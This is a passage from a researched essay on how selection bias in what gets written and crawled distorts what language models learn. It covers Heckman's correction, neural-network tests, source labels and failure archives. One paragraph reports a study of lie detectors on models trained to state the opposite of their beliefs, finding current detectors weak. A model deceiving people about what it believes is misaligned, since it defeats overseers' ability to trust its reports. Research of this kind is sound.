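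These probabilities are the long-run frequencies if the speaker tosses a coin whenever there is a choice. Of 6,000 rolls, about 3,000 lead to the first announcement, including about 1,000 rolls of 1 and 500 rolls of 3. The prediction is also safe if the speaker chooses in some other way. Its log loss is 1.10 when the number is 1, 2, 5 or 6 and 1.79 when it is 3 or 4, whichever announcement the speaker makes, so the average is 1.33 under every protocol. Equal probabilities always give a loss of 1.39. In Monty Hall, the cautious rule gives the familiar probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

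The method requires the probability of each outcome before any message arrives and a complete list of the possible messages. Both are known for a die, but neither is known for a corpus. In the example of the firms, the prior probability is the survival rate, which is what the reader wants to find out. Cautious updating can therefore help someone interpret one statement about one firm, but it can't extract a base rate from a collection of statements.

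Assuming the worst case may also be too cautious. As van Ommen and colleagues point out, few senders try to be as uninformative as possible. A newspaper wants to sell copies and a company wants to look good. A reader who models these motives could do better than the worst case.

### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman developed a way to estimate the selection process along with the outcome, and applied it to women's labour supply. Researchers see a wage only for women who work, and a woman with a good offer is more likely to take a job, so the observed wages overstate what the other women could earn. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated this bias as the result of leaving a variable out of the regression, and showed how to estimate that variable and include it.

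The model has two equations:

selection: a case enters the data if w'γ + u > 0

outcome: y = f(x) + ε, seen only if the case enters

The features x affect the outcome, the features w affect selection, and γ holds the weights on w. The terms u and ε contain everything the analyst doesn't observe. Heckman assumed that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If y is a firm's profit margin, u might include the founder's charm. If charm attracts customers as well as journalists, ρ is positive.

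A case whose observed features make selection unlikely needs a high u to get in, and if ρ is positive its ε will tend to be high too. For normal variables the average excess has an exact form:

average y among selected cases = f(x) + ρσλ(w'γ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of ε. The function λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the normal density at w'γ divided by the cumulative probability there. It equals the average u among selected cases with those features. λ is 0.11 when the chance of selection is 95 percent, 0.80 when it is 50 percent and 2.06 when it is 5 percent, so the bias is largest for cases that were least likely to be selected.

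In Heckman's method, the analyst first estimates γ with a probit regression, which uses a normal curve to predict whether each case was selected. This step uses every case, including those with no recorded outcome. The analyst then computes λ for each selected case and adds it to the outcome regression. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and subtracting the λ term leaves f(x).

It is difficult to tell f(x) apart from the correction. If the same features appear in both equations, λ is also a function of x, and a flexible f can absorb it. Only the assumed normal distribution then separates the two. An instrument, a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, solves this problem because it lets λ vary while x stays the same.

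For example, suppose that half of the firms in towns with a local newspaper get an account, compared with 5 percent of similar firms in towns without one. Among firms with accounts, the average profit margin is 7.0 percent in towns with a newspaper and 13.3 percent in towns without one. If newspapers don't affect profits, the gap of 6.3 points must come from selection. Dividing the gap by the difference in λ (2.06 − 0.80 = 1.26) gives ρσ = 5. Subtracting 5 × 0.80 from 7.0, or 5 × 2.06 from 13.3, gives a true average of about 3 percent for both groups of towns.

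The correction depends on newspapers having no separate connection to firms' profits. But advertising in a newspaper might raise a firm's profits, and prosperous towns may be more likely to support a newspaper. An analyst can't rule out these possibilities from the accounts, so they have to defend the instrument with knowledge about newspapers and towns.

Kim and Lee (2025) show in *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* that selection can be corrected without an instrument if the outcome depends linearly on x and the chance of selection depends on x in a suitably nonlinear way. For example, if firms with 5 and 50 employees are equally likely to get an account, the selection bias in this model is the same for both sizes, so the difference in their average profits reflects size alone.

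A neural network violates the first condition, because its f can take almost any shape. Kim and Lee's method also can't separate the regression's intercept from the selection bias, so it recovers differences, such as the wage gap between men and women, but not levels, such as an average wage or the survival rate of firms.

Even economists have found the standard method hard to use well. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed simulation studies and recommended that analysts check whether λ is nearly a linear combination of the other variables (collinearity) before choosing an estimator. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of published applications, found important errors in the vast majority, including miscalculated inverse Mills ratios. It also warns that collinearity can greatly inflate standard errors even when the method is applied correctly.

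When no instrument is available, an analyst can fix ρσ at several values and report how the answer changes. With data only from towns that have newspapers, values of ρσ from 0 to 8 would put the true average margin between 7.0 and 0.6 percent. Reporting this range doesn't establish which value is right, but it is an honest way to state the uncertainty.

### Howe's test on neural networks

The usual correction in machine learning is importance weighting. Developers estimate each example's probability of selection from its observed features and weight it by the inverse, so an example with a 10 percent chance counts ten times. This corrects the mix of features in the data, and it works if selection is ignorable given those features. It can't correct a sample in which successful firms got more attention than unsuccessful firms of the same size and sector.

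Newer methods often keep the same assumption. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) assumes that, among cases with the same treatment and recorded features, selection is unrelated to the outcome. It leaves unobserved common causes for an extended version.

In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails, using artificial data for which the true answer was known. Each outcome was a wavy curve in an input x, which ranged from −3 to 3, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of selection fell from about 95 percent at low x to about 5 percent at high x. Selection also depended on a hidden term, whose correlation with the noise Howe varied from 0 to 0.9. In half of the conditions, it depended on a random number z as well, which served as the instrument.

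Howe replaced Heckman's outcome equation with a neural network, trained five copies, and measured uncertainty as their disagreement plus the estimated noise. Each method produced intervals that should contain 90 percent of new outcomes. The results below are for a correlation of 0.9, in the region where the chance of selection was 30 percent or less. The last column shows how far the average prediction was from the true curve.

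| Method | Instrument | Interval coverage (should be 90%) | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ensemble of networks | Present | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Importance weighting with the true selection probabilities | Present | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Two-step correction | Present | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Two-step correction | Absent | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Joint correction | Absent | 84.7% | 0.582 |

The plain ensemble failed because all five networks learned the average outcome among selected cases, which was too high, and their predictions agreed. Sparse data did not cause the failure, since the ensemble did fine in the same region when the correlation was zero.

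Importance weighting did even worse, although Howe gave it the exact selection probabilities, which analysts normally have to estimate. A case with a small chance of selection usually got in because its hidden term was high, so its noise tended to be high too. Giving such cases more weight amplified the bias. This is the experiment's clearest result, and it also applies to attempts to fix a corpus by giving more weight to rare kinds of page.

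The two-step correction's intervals covered nearly the nominal 90 percent of outcomes when the instrument, z, was present, but only 40.3 percent without it. The correction still helped a little, since the plain ensemble covered 28.8 percent in the same runs. The 64.4 percent in the table is not the right comparison because removing z makes selection harsher. An unlikely case can no longer be selected through a favourable z and needs a high hidden term instead.

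The joint correction, which fits both equations at once, gives the most misleading result. Without an instrument, its coverage was 84.7 percent, so anyone who looked only at coverage would have thought that the correction had worked. But its average prediction was off by 0.582, more than the standard deviation of the noise, and it estimated the correlation at 0.14 when the truth was 0.9. Its intervals contained most outcomes because the five networks gave quite different answers, which made the intervals wide. This width came from the unstable fit rather than from the lack of information in the data, which could have justified it. The two-step method had the same lack of information and gave much narrower intervals.

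The network's flexibility caused a further problem when Howe trained the joint model in the ordinary way. The network absorbed the correction into its own curve, and in one tuning run the estimated correlation fell to 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Holding the correlation at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 training rounds fixed this, and the model then estimated 0.90 correctly when it had an instrument.

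The artificial data suited Heckman's model because the errors were normal and the instrument was valid. Howe's tests on real California house prices and wine quality scores were harder, although the selection was still artificial and Howe supplied an instrument. The two-step method had the lowest calibration error among the methods that worked from selected data, but its intervals covered only 77.5 percent of house prices and 64.1 percent of wine scores in the regions where selection was unlikely. Even a model trained on all of the wine data had intervals that were too narrow.

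Howe also tried the method on real scores from Papers with Code, a website that collected the results machine-learning papers reported on standard tests. Researchers choose which tests to report, so the missing scores are unlikely to be missing at random. Howe fitted Heckman's model without an instrument, and in 8 of 13 fits the estimated correlation went to exactly 1 or −1, a standard sign that the data can't determine it. The other estimates differed even in sign, with 0.87 for one pair of image tests and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments.

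The method failed in this last test, which is the most relevant to text because people chose what to publish for their own reasons and nobody added an instrument.

### Two earlier attempts in machine learning

Some machine-learning researchers had already tried to model how people select training data. One attempt came from a puzzle about Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their internal settings instead of a single best choice. In practice, these networks predicted better when researchers artificially sharpened that distribution into what is called a cold posterior. But Bayesian inference with correct assumptions should not require sharpening.

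Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that the assumptions ignored curation. Suppose several people label each image, and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. If each labeller independently says "cat" with probability p, then all S labellers say it with probability p to the power S. For three labellers, this is 0.73 when p is 0.9 and 0.22 when p is 0.6. A unanimous label is therefore strong evidence against any setting of the network under which the image is ambiguous. Raising the probabilities to the power S has the same effect as sharpening.

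Aitchison tested this in several ways. Sharpening helped much more on galaxy images chosen for high agreement among volunteers than on randomly chosen ones. On everyday photographs, it helped a lot when the network was trained on one label per image, and very little when it was trained on all of the roughly 50 labels people had given each image. Adding wrong labels removed the benefit and eventually reversed it.

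Fully accounting for the selection would require one more term, for the images that the labellers discarded. Computing it requires knowing what those images were like, and a published dataset doesn't include them. The usual practice of sharpening omits this term.

A year later the explanation looked much weaker. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) trained networks on two curated image datasets without data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the images. Sharpening gave no benefit, although the curation was the same as before. They also simulated curation, using copies of a trained network as labellers. Sharpening helped when they curated both the training and the test images, but not when they curated only the training images. Sharpening also helped when they trained on small random subsets,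 which suggested that the networks' prior assumptions partly explained its benefit.

So curation can produce the effect, but it probably wasn't the main cause in those datasets. The simulation with uncurated test images matters more here. Extra confidence helped when the test images had passed the same filter as the training images, but not on the full range of images.

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, studied selection in text. The proportion of women among people born in a given year has hardly changed over the centuries. But women long had less access to the resources that make someone notable enough for a Wikipedia biography, and this gap has narrowed. Birth date and gender are therefore related among people with biographies, although they are unrelated in the general population. Statisticians call this collider bias because it comes from selecting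 on something that both variables affect.

McMilin gave language models sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and recorded the probability of each pronoun in the blank. As the year increased from 1801 to 2001, the models gave female pronouns more probability. The sentences don't indicate gender, so the models had apparently learned this relation from selected text. Other features of the training text could have contributed, since the models' makers had not recorded who was left out.

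McMilin proposes using the bias as a warning sign. If changing an irrelevant date changes the predicted pronoun, then the sentence probably doesn't determine the pronoun. For one model, changing the date moved the probability by 20 percentage points in a sentence where a doctor tells "someone" about going on holiday, and by 0.1 points where the pronoun clearly referred to a man. McMilin did not try to remove the bias, citing a theorem that the true relation can't be recovered from selected data alone unless selection is independent of the outcome once the input is known.

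McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, tried this on models up to GPT-4 Turbo, which are now old. The models had to distinguish sentences that determine the pronoun from sentences that don't, a task on which guessing would score 50 percent. The best models scored about 85 percent, but GPT-4 scored 62 percent and identified only about a quarter of the undetermined sentences. McMilin suggests that later models may have seen the test sentences in training. Model size had little effect on the underlying bias, while tuning after pretraining had a larger effect.

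This is evidence that selection can leave a usable trace in a model's probabilities. But the method worked because McMilin already knew that gender doesn't depend on the date. People ask a model most questions, such as whether fast-growing bakeries survive, because they don't know which relations hold in the world.

### What could serve as an instrument for web text

An instrument for a corpus must affect which texts are included without affecting the facts they describe. Howe suggests that machine-learning datasets often contain such variables, including the sensor, site, annotator or batch that produced an example. For web text, the obvious candidates are crawling accidents, server outages, and the random seeds developers use to sample pages. There doesn't seem to be a published test of any of these.

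Random seeds and crawl accidents are close to truly random, but they act at the wrong stage. Suppose a fault makes a crawler lose half of the pages in some regions, whatever the pages say. If an affected region had 80 accounts of survivors and 45 of failures, about half of each would remain, and about 64 percent would still describe success. Comparing it with unaffected regions would show no difference, because the bias arose earlier, when people decided what to write.

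Fitting Heckman's model with a single selection equation could even mislead an analyst. The analyst would see that the chance of selection differed between regions while the share of successes stayed the same. The estimated correlation would then be near zero, which would suggest that there was no selection bias.

Economists have models with several selection equations. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (2025) covers cases where unobserved factors affect both the outcome and the chance of selection. Such a model could treat writing and crawling as separate stages, but the writing stage would generally still need its own instrument.

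Server outages are not entirely random. A brief power cut has nothing to do with the bakery whose page it takes offline, but a site that stays down may belong to a firm that closed. An analyst would have to separate the two kinds of outage, perhaps by checking whether the site came back.

A more promising instrument would affect editors. When an earthquake abroad fills the news, there is less room for stories about local firms, and editors run only the ones they find most interesting. If success stories make up a larger share of that coverage on such days, this suggests that editors prefer them. The earthquake is very unlikely to affect whether a bakery survives. However, an editor may hold a story until the next day, which would weaken the instrument.

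Even with a perfect instrument, the first step of Heckman's method needs the features of cases that were not selected. Developers have a list of the pages that a filter discarded, so they could read a sample of those pages instead of modelling the selection. A list of firms that nobody wrote about would have to come from another source.

### From one outcome to a general model

Heckman's model corrects one outcome, with one set of features and one selection process. A general language model answers questions about thousands of outcomes, each with its own selection process. Newspaper coverage might help correct an estimate of profits, but not one of medieval trade. Howe found opposite signs for image tests and machine translation, which suggests that selection may differ even within one field, though fits without an instrument are weak evidence for this.

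Building the correction into next-word training looks impractical. The joint version of Heckman's model adds a term to the training objective for each case that was not selected, so developers would need a record for each text that nobody wrote. The training process would also have to distinguish instruments from other variables, and nothing leads a network that predicts text from its whole context to keep them separate. Howe's result with the joint model suggests that the network would tend to absorb the correction.

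A general model could instead correct for selection when someone asks it a question. It would identify the accounts it is relying on and adjust its estimate for how they came to exist, much as a person who understands Monty Hall takes the host's rule into account. The correction could vary by subject, and the model could give a range where it had only a rough estimate of the reporting ratio. This seems much more realistic for language models than changing the training objective.

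Correcting for selection requires the model to know something about the selection protocol for each question. In the Monty Hall problem, whoever poses the puzzle states the host's rule for opening doors. Journalists and companies seldom include their selection rules with what they publish, although some of those rules appear in print elsewhere.

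## The view that the text itself says what was left out

People often publish work about what others left out. Researchers enter clinical trials in public registries before anyone knows the results, so readers can look for trials that never led to a paper. Meta-analysts, who pool the results of many studies, check for signs that some studies are missing. Psychologists publish failed replications, statistical offices count firms that no journalist visited, and many essayists have written about survivorship bias. All of this can end up in a training corpus alongside the magazine profiles.

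In the example of the 1,000 firms, 64 percent of the accounts describe survivors, although only 10 percent of the firms survived. Suppose the corpus also contains a government table with the 10 percent figure. A model could take the survival rate directly from the table. It could also compare the two figures to work out that survivors are 16 times as likely as failures to be written about. It might then use that ratio where no table exists. If half of the accounts of cafés that tried the same strategy describe survivors, dividing even odds by 16 gives a survival rate of about 6 percent, provided that journalists favor survivors among cafés about as much as they do among the other firms.

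A model that worked this way would hold one estimate of how often people mention an outcome and another of how often it happens.

### Predicting text by modelling its causes

Few authors defend this view specifically as a way to account for selection. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the most explicit argument for it, comparing a language model to a system that predicts what a camera in a room will show. Such a system needs some model of both the room and the camera. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training data, including what people put online and how developers scrape and filter it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good enough predictor would represent the world, how the world shapes the internet, and how developers collect text from it. It would then represent the facts separately from how they are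 reported.

In a related argument, Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting the results section of a scientific paper takes more than copying scientists' style, because the results depend on what happened in the experiment. Predicting someone's errors also differs from making them, since an actor can perform another person's mistakes without sharing them. By the same reasoning, a model could predict a magazine's enthusiasm for fast expansion without overestimating how often such expansion works. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had shown only that the training task is prediction, not how the trained model works.

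Training does reward some knowledge of reporting habits. Suppose trade magazines published 70 of the 125 accounts, 66 of them about survivors, and local newspapers published the other 55, 14 of them about survivors. A model that ignores where an account appeared has an average log loss of 0.65. Learning how often each type of publication covers survivors lowers this to 0.37.

But the whole improvement comes from firms that somebody wrote about. Learning what happened to the other 875 firms would not help a model predict these accounts, only documents that depend on those firms, such as the government table. Hubinger and colleagues similarly expect that a model would represent the immediate surroundings of people who write text in more detail than distant parts of the world, because extra detail about distant parts does little to improve its predictions.

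### Three premises

The optimistic view is right only if the corpus contains adequate descriptions of the relevant selection, the model learns them in training, and it applies them without a reminder when someone asks a question that the selection affects.

The log-loss argument was that perfect training reproduces the corpus distribution, including its biases. This is compatible with the claim that the corpus describes its own selection. It also supports the claim that the model will learn those descriptions, because the government table and the essays on survivorship bias are training text too. The argument gives more reason to doubt that the model will apply them, because the loss rewards the model for predicting the 10 percent figure in a statistical table, but not for using it when a user asks whether to open three more branches.

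Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that training might teach a model to track the truth. An investor who cares only about profit still benefits from accurate beliefs about firms, and a system that only predicts words might benefit in the same way. They add that in some environments accurate beliefs bring little advantage, so whether models have them is largely an empirical question.

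It is hard to tell a model's estimates of mention from its estimates of truth by looking inside the model. Researchers have tried using probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether the model represents a statement as true. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on statements about subjects such as animals and cities. The probes classified about 82 percent of scientific statements correctly, but when the statements contained a negation, accuracy fell to about 40 percent, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes that look for logical consistency instead of learning from labelled examples, and warned that these could pick out what is commonly believed rather than what is true. A probe with that fault could not separate the two kinds of estimate.

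Their experiments used a 2023 model, but the problem remains. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believed. The detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A detector based on the models' written reasoning reached 82 percent balanced accuracy, partly because the tests favoured beliefs that appear in such reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

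Models' answers provide some evidence too. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked models 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had learned what people say. However, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were better at naming the typical colours of objects, even where word counts pointed to the wrong colour. So models that learn from text don't always copy its proportions.

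### When silence is evidence

A model that knew how people report things could also learn from the absence of a report. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this the "no news shortcut" in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*. Someone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower collapsed can safely conclude that it is still standing. But a friend of Goldberg's used the same reasoning to deny that extreme world poverty had fallen, because he thought he would have heard about it by now. Goldberg has also written a philosophical essay on this reasoning, "If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now".

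The strength of the inference depends on the reporting rate r, the probability that a report would have reached the reader if the event had happened. If nobody invents reports, Bayes' theorem gives

odds after silence = prior odds × (1 − r)

If an event has a prior probability of 10 percent and would be reported 95 percent of the time if it happened, the absence of a report lowers its probability to about 0.6 percent. If it would be reported only 20 percent of the time, the absence of a report lowers its probability only to about 8 percent.

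According to Goldberg, the shortcut assumes that the facts are easy to observe, that reporters are competent and manage to publish, and that the reader would come across the result. If observation, competent reporting, publication and reaching the reader each have a 90 percent chance, only 66 percent of true claims reach the reader, and silence lowers a claim's probability from 10 percent to 3.7 percent. A report reaches a language model only if it is also crawled, kept after filtering and learned. A model may not retain a fact that appeared once in its corpus, so a claim's absence from the model's memory is weaker evidence against it than its absence from the corpus.

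Historians have long debated the same inference, which they call the "argument from silence". In an 1898 handbook of historical method, Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos accepted it only under strict conditions, for example when an author set out to record every fact of a certain kind and knew them all. Pliny the Younger's two long letters about the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD show why they were cautious, since neither letter mentions Pompeii.

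Silence from many sources can be much stronger evidence than silence from one, but only if the sources are independent. If ten newspapers would each independently report the event with probability 20 percent, silence from all ten lowers the probability that it happened from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. If they all reprint the same agency's stories, the probability falls only to 8 percent, the same as with one newspaper. Copying is common online. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) cites an estimate that only 33 percent of online news articles are original.

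A model therefore needs a separate reporting rate for each kind of fact rather than one average rate. Suppose it gives equal probability to reporting rates of 95 percent and 20 percent for some kind of event. It should then give each unreported event of that kind about a 4.5 percent chance of having happened. Among 1,000 such events, it would expect about 45 to have happened. The real number would be about 6 if the rate is 95 percent or about 82 if it is 20 percent, and the model could not determine which from more silence.

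### Selected descriptions of selection

A weakness of the optimistic view is that people write about selection only where someone had a reason to study it. Medicine has registries and a large literature on unpublished trials, but there is probably no study of which bakeries get into trade magazines. The existing descriptions may also favour dramatic cases. A failed replication of a famous experiment attracts more attention than a successful replication of an obscure one, so a model could end up too sceptical in some fields and not sceptical enough in others.

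The best reply is that even a rough description is much better than none. For the firms, knowing only that the reporting ratio lay between 4 and 40 was enough to rule out 64 percent. Some documents are also much less selective than others. A business register that the law requires every firm to join includes firms whether or not their stories are interesting.

This reply works when the description is correct about the direction of the bias, and when a reader can tell a nearly complete register from one that only looks complete. A model that applied the ratio of 16 to a sample with no selection bias would lower a correct estimate of 64 percent to 10 percent.

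### Omissions that leave no trace

Some things never affect any document. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own argument, since a user cannot get information out of the model if it could not be observed in a way that put it into the training data. Clever prompting does not get around this. They point out that a prompt can only condition a model on what it would observe, such as a document with certain words in it, and not on a fact about the world. If someone asks for the complete records of every bakery that failed, the model predicts what such records would look like, and the plausible details it fills in are not evidence about any bakery.

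Small features of a website can determine whether an omission leaves a trace. Scholten and colleagues give the example of programming forums, where most of the useful text consists of answers from people who had one. They argue that a model learns what people say when they can answer, but not how often nobody could, so it invents a function instead of outputting "I don't know". But a forum that keeps its unanswered questions online shows where answers are missing. A model could learn from those pages which problems tend to go unanswered, if the developers' filters keep them.

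If nobody wrote about a bakery, no page in the training data shows that it is missing. A defender of the optimistic view can reply that a model only needs to know how many bakeries are missing and how they tend to differ from the others. It might estimate both from similar trades that do have registers. I think this is a reasonable reply for small businesses, which are alike in many ways, but it helps little with a subject unlike anything people have counted.

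### Knowing about a bias and correcting for it

Scholten and colleagues take their title from research on human judgment, where "metacognitive myopia" is the tendency to use information quite accurately while ignoring where it came from and whether it is valid. They argue that language models have the same weakness because nothing in their design monitors the sources of their training text or controls for its repetition.

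Their paper is theoretical, and part of its argument is unconvincing. They say a model treats training text as true by default, since all of it shapes the model's weights. But training a model to predict both a conspiracy forum and a medical journal teaches it how each continues, which doesn't require treating either as true. Even so, a model could have all the relevant knowledge and fail to use it, just as a person who can explain survivorship bias may still take advice from a billionaire's memoir.

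Experiments on other biases suggest this concern is real. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models on eight cognitive biases. Models with more than 32 billion parameters showed less bias in only 39.5 percent of cases. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9 percent, but made one worse. *CogBias* (2026) tested three models and found that prompts designed to reduce bias substantially reduced what it calls response biases but made judgment biases worse. Neither study tested selection in training data, but both are evidence against assuming that a larger model or a warning will produce the right correction.

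In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that some of the biases researchers report are not biases. In one example, researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of pairs of drugs, 85.2 percent of which did not interact. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and asked the model to choose among five labels. They expected an unbiased model to give each label a 20 percent chance, but when trained on the full set, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" about 72 percent of the time. Thorstad replies that a good Bayesian with no other information should rely on what it has learned about how common each label is, and if anything, the model relied on this too little.

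This is a good defence of how the model used its data, but it doesn't show that the data represent the world. Thorstad explicitly sets aside the question of unrepresentative training data. Thorstad also says that if many examples of a category come to mind quickly, this is some evidence that the category is common in our experience, "and hence in the ...". Selection undermines that last step from experience to the world. Anyone who reads the 125 accounts will read about more survivors than failures, and a model that relied on them in the way Thorstad recommends would answer 64 percent.

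A better reply to the problem of unused knowledge is that many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model could use that reasoning to work out who would have written about a failed bakery, and then look for a business register. But it would first have to identify selection as a possible problem, and a question about how often bakeries survive contains no hint that most of the failed ones are missing from the training data.

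## The view that the missing information must be added from outside

If a corpus lacks evidence about what it leaves out, somebody could collect that evidence and give it to the model, either during training or when a user asks a question. Researchers have proposed adding records of failed experiments, labels showing where documents came from, public accounts of what corpora contain, and samples taken from the world instead of the web. In the firms example, a reader of the 125 accounts needed to know that survivors were 16 times as likely as failures to get one. The proposals differ a lot in whether they would supply anything like that number.

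### Training on recorded failures

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that training on more scientific papers can't restore what publishing removes. Papers leave out most failed attempts. They also leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that researchers rarely write down, such as which published recipes for a material work only after undocumented adjustments.

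The obvious remedy for the first gap is to publish the failures. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that researchers used to have a good economic reason not to publish them, because finding a relevant failure in the literature could cost more than repeating the experiment. This reason no longer holds, because language models can search a huge archive cheaply. Lee also hypothesizes that training on failures would correct models' tendency to overestimate success, and proposes testing this on clinical trials.

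Lee distinguishes failures caused by a flawed method from negative results of sound experiments, and adds a third type for cases where nobody can tell which happened. A negative result from a sound experiment is evidence about nature, while a failure caused by a flawed method is mostly evidence about which methods to avoid. Lee warns that publishing many failure reports without sorting them could be worse than the current lack of reports.

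Adding failures would change a model's probabilities, but not necessarily to the right values. Of the 125 accounts of firms, 80 describe survivors. If a developer adds accounts of 275 more failures, the share describing survivors falls from 64 to 20 percent. If the developer adds all 855 undocumented failures, it falls to about 8 percent, below the true rate of 10 percent, because the 20 undocumented survivors are still missing. Adding exactly 675 would give the right answer, but the developer would have to know the survival rate already to choose that number.

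The best-known experiments on this come from chemistry. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a model that reads chemical formulas as text and predicts a reaction's products. It had learned from about 400,000 reactions in US patents, which mostly record successes. They then trained it further on 22 successes and 748 failures from a narrow class of reactions.

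With 22 successes, ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the successes alone) gave 54.9 percent accuracy. Toniato and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate failures from successes and used its scores to reward the model's predictions, which raised accuracy to 58.6 percent. With 220 successes, fine-tuning did better, at 68.5 percent against 63.2 percent for the reward method. Failures therefore helped when successes were scarce, though the gain was modest and varied between splits of the data.

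The researchers made these failures artificially, by moving an atom to the wrong place in the correct product. They also tried failures from real experiments, counting a yield of 1 percent or less as a failure. When the model had few successes to learn from, the method raised accuracy on validation data from 61.0 to 64.4 percent. On the test data, the share of reactions with the right product among the model's top ten predictions rose only from 42.7 to 44.1 percent.

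Toniato and colleagues measured accuracy only on reactions that worked. A model could get better at predicting the products of these reactions and still greatly overestimate how often reactions succeed. Their results are good evidence that failed reactions contain useful information about chemistry, but they don't test Lee's claim about overestimating success.

### An archive of failures is also selected

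People choose what to try, so even a complete record of failed attempts would be a selected sample of the things that don't work. In *FREA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked two chemists to judge whether 751 reactions were feasible under some reasonable conditions. Of these, 93 were real experiments with a recorded yield of zero, and the chemists judged 79 of them feasible. Yu and colleagues point out that whoever ran these experiments presumably expected them to work. A model that learned from such an archive that these reactions are infeasible would usually be wrong, and the archive would contain few hopeless reactions because chemists rarely bother to try them.

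Developers can generate infeasible reactions by computer, but this introduces its own selection. Yu and colleagues trained a model on infeasible reactions from five generation methods and scored it by how often it ranked a feasible reaction above an infeasible one, where guessing would score 50. Its average score across four sources of reactions rose from 72.8 to 75.2. On proposals from reaction-planning software, which such a model would have to screen in practice, the score fell from 78.9 to 77.0. These are single training runs, so the small differences may be noise.

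The changes were much larger for particular kinds of generated failure. The score rose from 32.5 to 94.2 for one kind and fell from 79.8 to 53.4 for another. The model seems to have learned partly how certain failures were generated, which is less useful than learning which reactions fail.

A better reply to the objection is to record attempts before anyone knows how they turn out. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems that run experiments should have to register each hypothesis in a public repository before testing it. An entry made before the test can't depend on the result. Software can do this automatically, so registration would take much less effort than it takes human researchers.

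Researchers would still choose which hypotheses to test, and some might never report their results. But the registry would show how many results are missing, which an archive of failures can't do without a count of attempts. By Manski's worst-case reasoning, if 5 percent of registered tests have no reported result, the success rate among registered hypotheses must lie within a range 5 percentage points wide.

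### Labelling documents by source

Developers usually know the address each web page came from, which is information about selection, but they withhold it from the model. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a simple way to supply it. For the first 90 percent of training, they put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, above each document. They computed the loss only on the document's words, so the model could use the address to predict the text but did not have to predict the address. For the last 10 percent, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

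A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten benchmarks. Ordinary training scored 55.7 percent with 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7 percent. The last stage was essential, since a model that always saw addresses in training scored only 50.3 percent when tested without them.

Write c for the source. Labels let the model learn P(y | x, c, S = 1), a separate distribution for each source, instead of one for the whole corpus. In the earlier example, trade magazines published 70 of the 125 accounts of firms and local newspapers published the other 55. The model could learn that 94 percent of the magazines' accounts describe survivors, compared with 25 percent of the newspapers'. But if a user asks about survival without naming a source, averaging over the sources gives

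0.56 × 94% + 0.44 × 25% = 64%

This is the same answer as before, because the labels sort the selected accounts without adding any firms that were left out.

Knowing a document's source is therefore different from knowing its chance of inclusion. The table shows what each would require.

| Source | Accounts of survivors | Accounts of failures | Share of all 100 survivors covered | Share of all 900 failures covered | Ratio of the two shares |
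| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade magazines | 66 | 4 | 66% | 0.4% | 149 |
| Local newspapers | 14 | 41 | 14% | 4.6% | 3.1 |

A model with labels can learn the two columns of accounts, but it can't learn the other columns from those labels because they depend on the total numbers of survivors and failures, which no label contains.

Labels would still help a model that could get the ratios from somewhere else. If all its accounts of cafés came from local newspapers, it should divide the odds by about 3, because dividing by 16 would correct far too much. It could do this only if the newspaper accounts were identified as such.

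### What the labels teach a model

Gao and colleagues also replaced each address with a random string that marked documents as coming from the same site without identifying the site. The average score was again 56.7 percent. The benefit on these benchmarks evidently came from grouping the documents, not from information about Wikipedia or other sites. They suggest that the model may learn to favour useful groups, or may just organise the text better, but say they don't know which.

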